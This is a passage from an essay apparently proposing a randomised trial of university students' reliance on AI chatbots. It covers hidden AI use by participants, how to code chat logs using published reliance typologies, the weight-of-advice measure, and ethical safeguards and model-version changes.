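Secret AI use is harder to prevent, as the pilot studies with programmers showed. Participants could use a chatbot on a phone the researchers don't know about. The researchers should pay people for taking the tests, not for obeying the rules, so that nobody has a financial reason to lie. They could also ask each week about other AI use and compare the answers with browser records from students who agree to share them.

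The main analysis should count everyone in their assigned group, as the Sierra Leone trial did, because removing rule-breakers would leave only the most disciplined students in the "stop" group. The researchers should also ask rule-breakers why they broke the rules, to distinguish those who tried hard to stop and failed, which is a sign of dependency, from those who decided the trial wasn't worth the trouble.

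### What conversation logs can show

Chat histories show how people relied on AI as well as how often. Hossain (2026) argues in *Four Types of LLM Reliance and Their Predictors Among Undergraduate Writers* that frequency is the least useful thing to know. Hossain surveyed 382 undergraduates and identified four types of user, which differ in how far students keep control of the ideas and how critically they judge the output. Only 4.5% were of the "dependent" type. However, the students described their own habits, and chat histories would show whether those who call themselves careful users really are.

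Zheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Do Students Rely on AI?*, developed a way to code the logs themselves. They studied 315 conversations in which 182 university students used ChatGPT for quiz questions in autumn 2023. For each conversation, they recorded whether the AI's answer was correct, whether it addressed the student's question, whether the student followed it, and whether the student's final answer was correct. Four yes-or-no codes give 16 combinations, but an incorrect answer never counts as addressing the question, which leaves 12. Some of them are easy to interpret:

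| AI correct | Addressed the question | Student followed it | Final answer correct | What probably happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | The student used good advice |
| Yes | Yes | No | No | The student rejected good advice |
| No | No | Yes | No | The AI's mistake misled the student |
| No | No | No | Yes | The student avoided the AI's mistake |

Zheng and colleagues call the first row "appropriate reliance", but that row could include a student who copied a correct answer and learned nothing. They tried to rule this out by measuring how closely students' messages matched the wording of the quiz questions, and found little similarity on average. This is somewhat reassuring, but students can also get a complete answer by asking for it in their own words.

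The trial would therefore need more codes, one for whether the student had made an attempt before asking and another for whether they asked for a finished answer, an explanation, a hint or a check of their own work. Zahra and colleagues used a similar scheme for chat logs that students handed in with their assignments. They sorted the students' uses of ChatGPT into answer generator, validator and co-thinker, and found that validator was the most common use.

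For the assisted tasks, researchers can ask students for a first answer before they consult the chatbot, then count how often they switch to the AI's answer when it is right and how often when it is wrong. If the answer is a number, researchers can also calculate the *weight of advice*, which is how far a student moves towards the AI's answer, divided by the gap between that answer and the student's first one. A student who first estimates 40, sees that the AI suggests 60 and settles on 55 has moved 15 of the 20 points, a weight of 0.75. A high weight is sensible when the AI is usually right, so researchers have to interpret it alongside the AI's accuracy.

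If about 1,050 students in the two groups with chatbots each had three conversations a day for 80 days, the trial would produce around 250,000 conversations, far too many for people to code. Two people could code a random sample of several hundred without knowing which group each conversation came from. An AI model could code the rest, provided it agreed with the two people about as well as they agreed with each other.

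Even a complete log may not show whether a student asked for a finished proof before trying the problem or after being stuck for an hour. Comparing students in the "continue" group by what they chose to ask would also bring back selection bias, which the randomised "hints only" group avoids.

### Ethics and changing models

The trial's main ethical risks fall on the students who stop using AI, since no one would start using it heavily for the study. Their coursework may get lower marks than that of classmates who still have a chatbot. To offset this, a university could let every participant count the supervised exam as their whole grade if that helped them. An independent panel should check the results halfway through and end the restrictions if one group is failing its courses.

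The trial should exempt assistive technology for students with disabilities, as New York's moratorium does. It should also restrict chatbots only for coursework, because suddenly cutting off someone who relies on one for company could do real harm. Collecting logs only from coursework accounts would keep researchers from seeing private conversations.

Consent also creates a scientific problem, because the most dependent students may refuse to join a trial that could take their chatbot away. The results would then understate how common or serious dependency is. Researchers could estimate by how much if they also gave the dependency questionnaire to students who refused to join.

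Finally, the chatbots will probably change during the term. An update wouldn't bias the comparison of unaided scores, because the three groups are random and work over the same months. But the result might then cover more than one model, since students might spend six weeks with one and six with a better one. The researchers could keep one version all term, but students who heard about the better model might secretly switch to it. A reasonable compromise is to let the everyday chatbot update on the same day for both groups that use it, record the date, and use one fixed version for all the assisted tasks and for the AI's own score.
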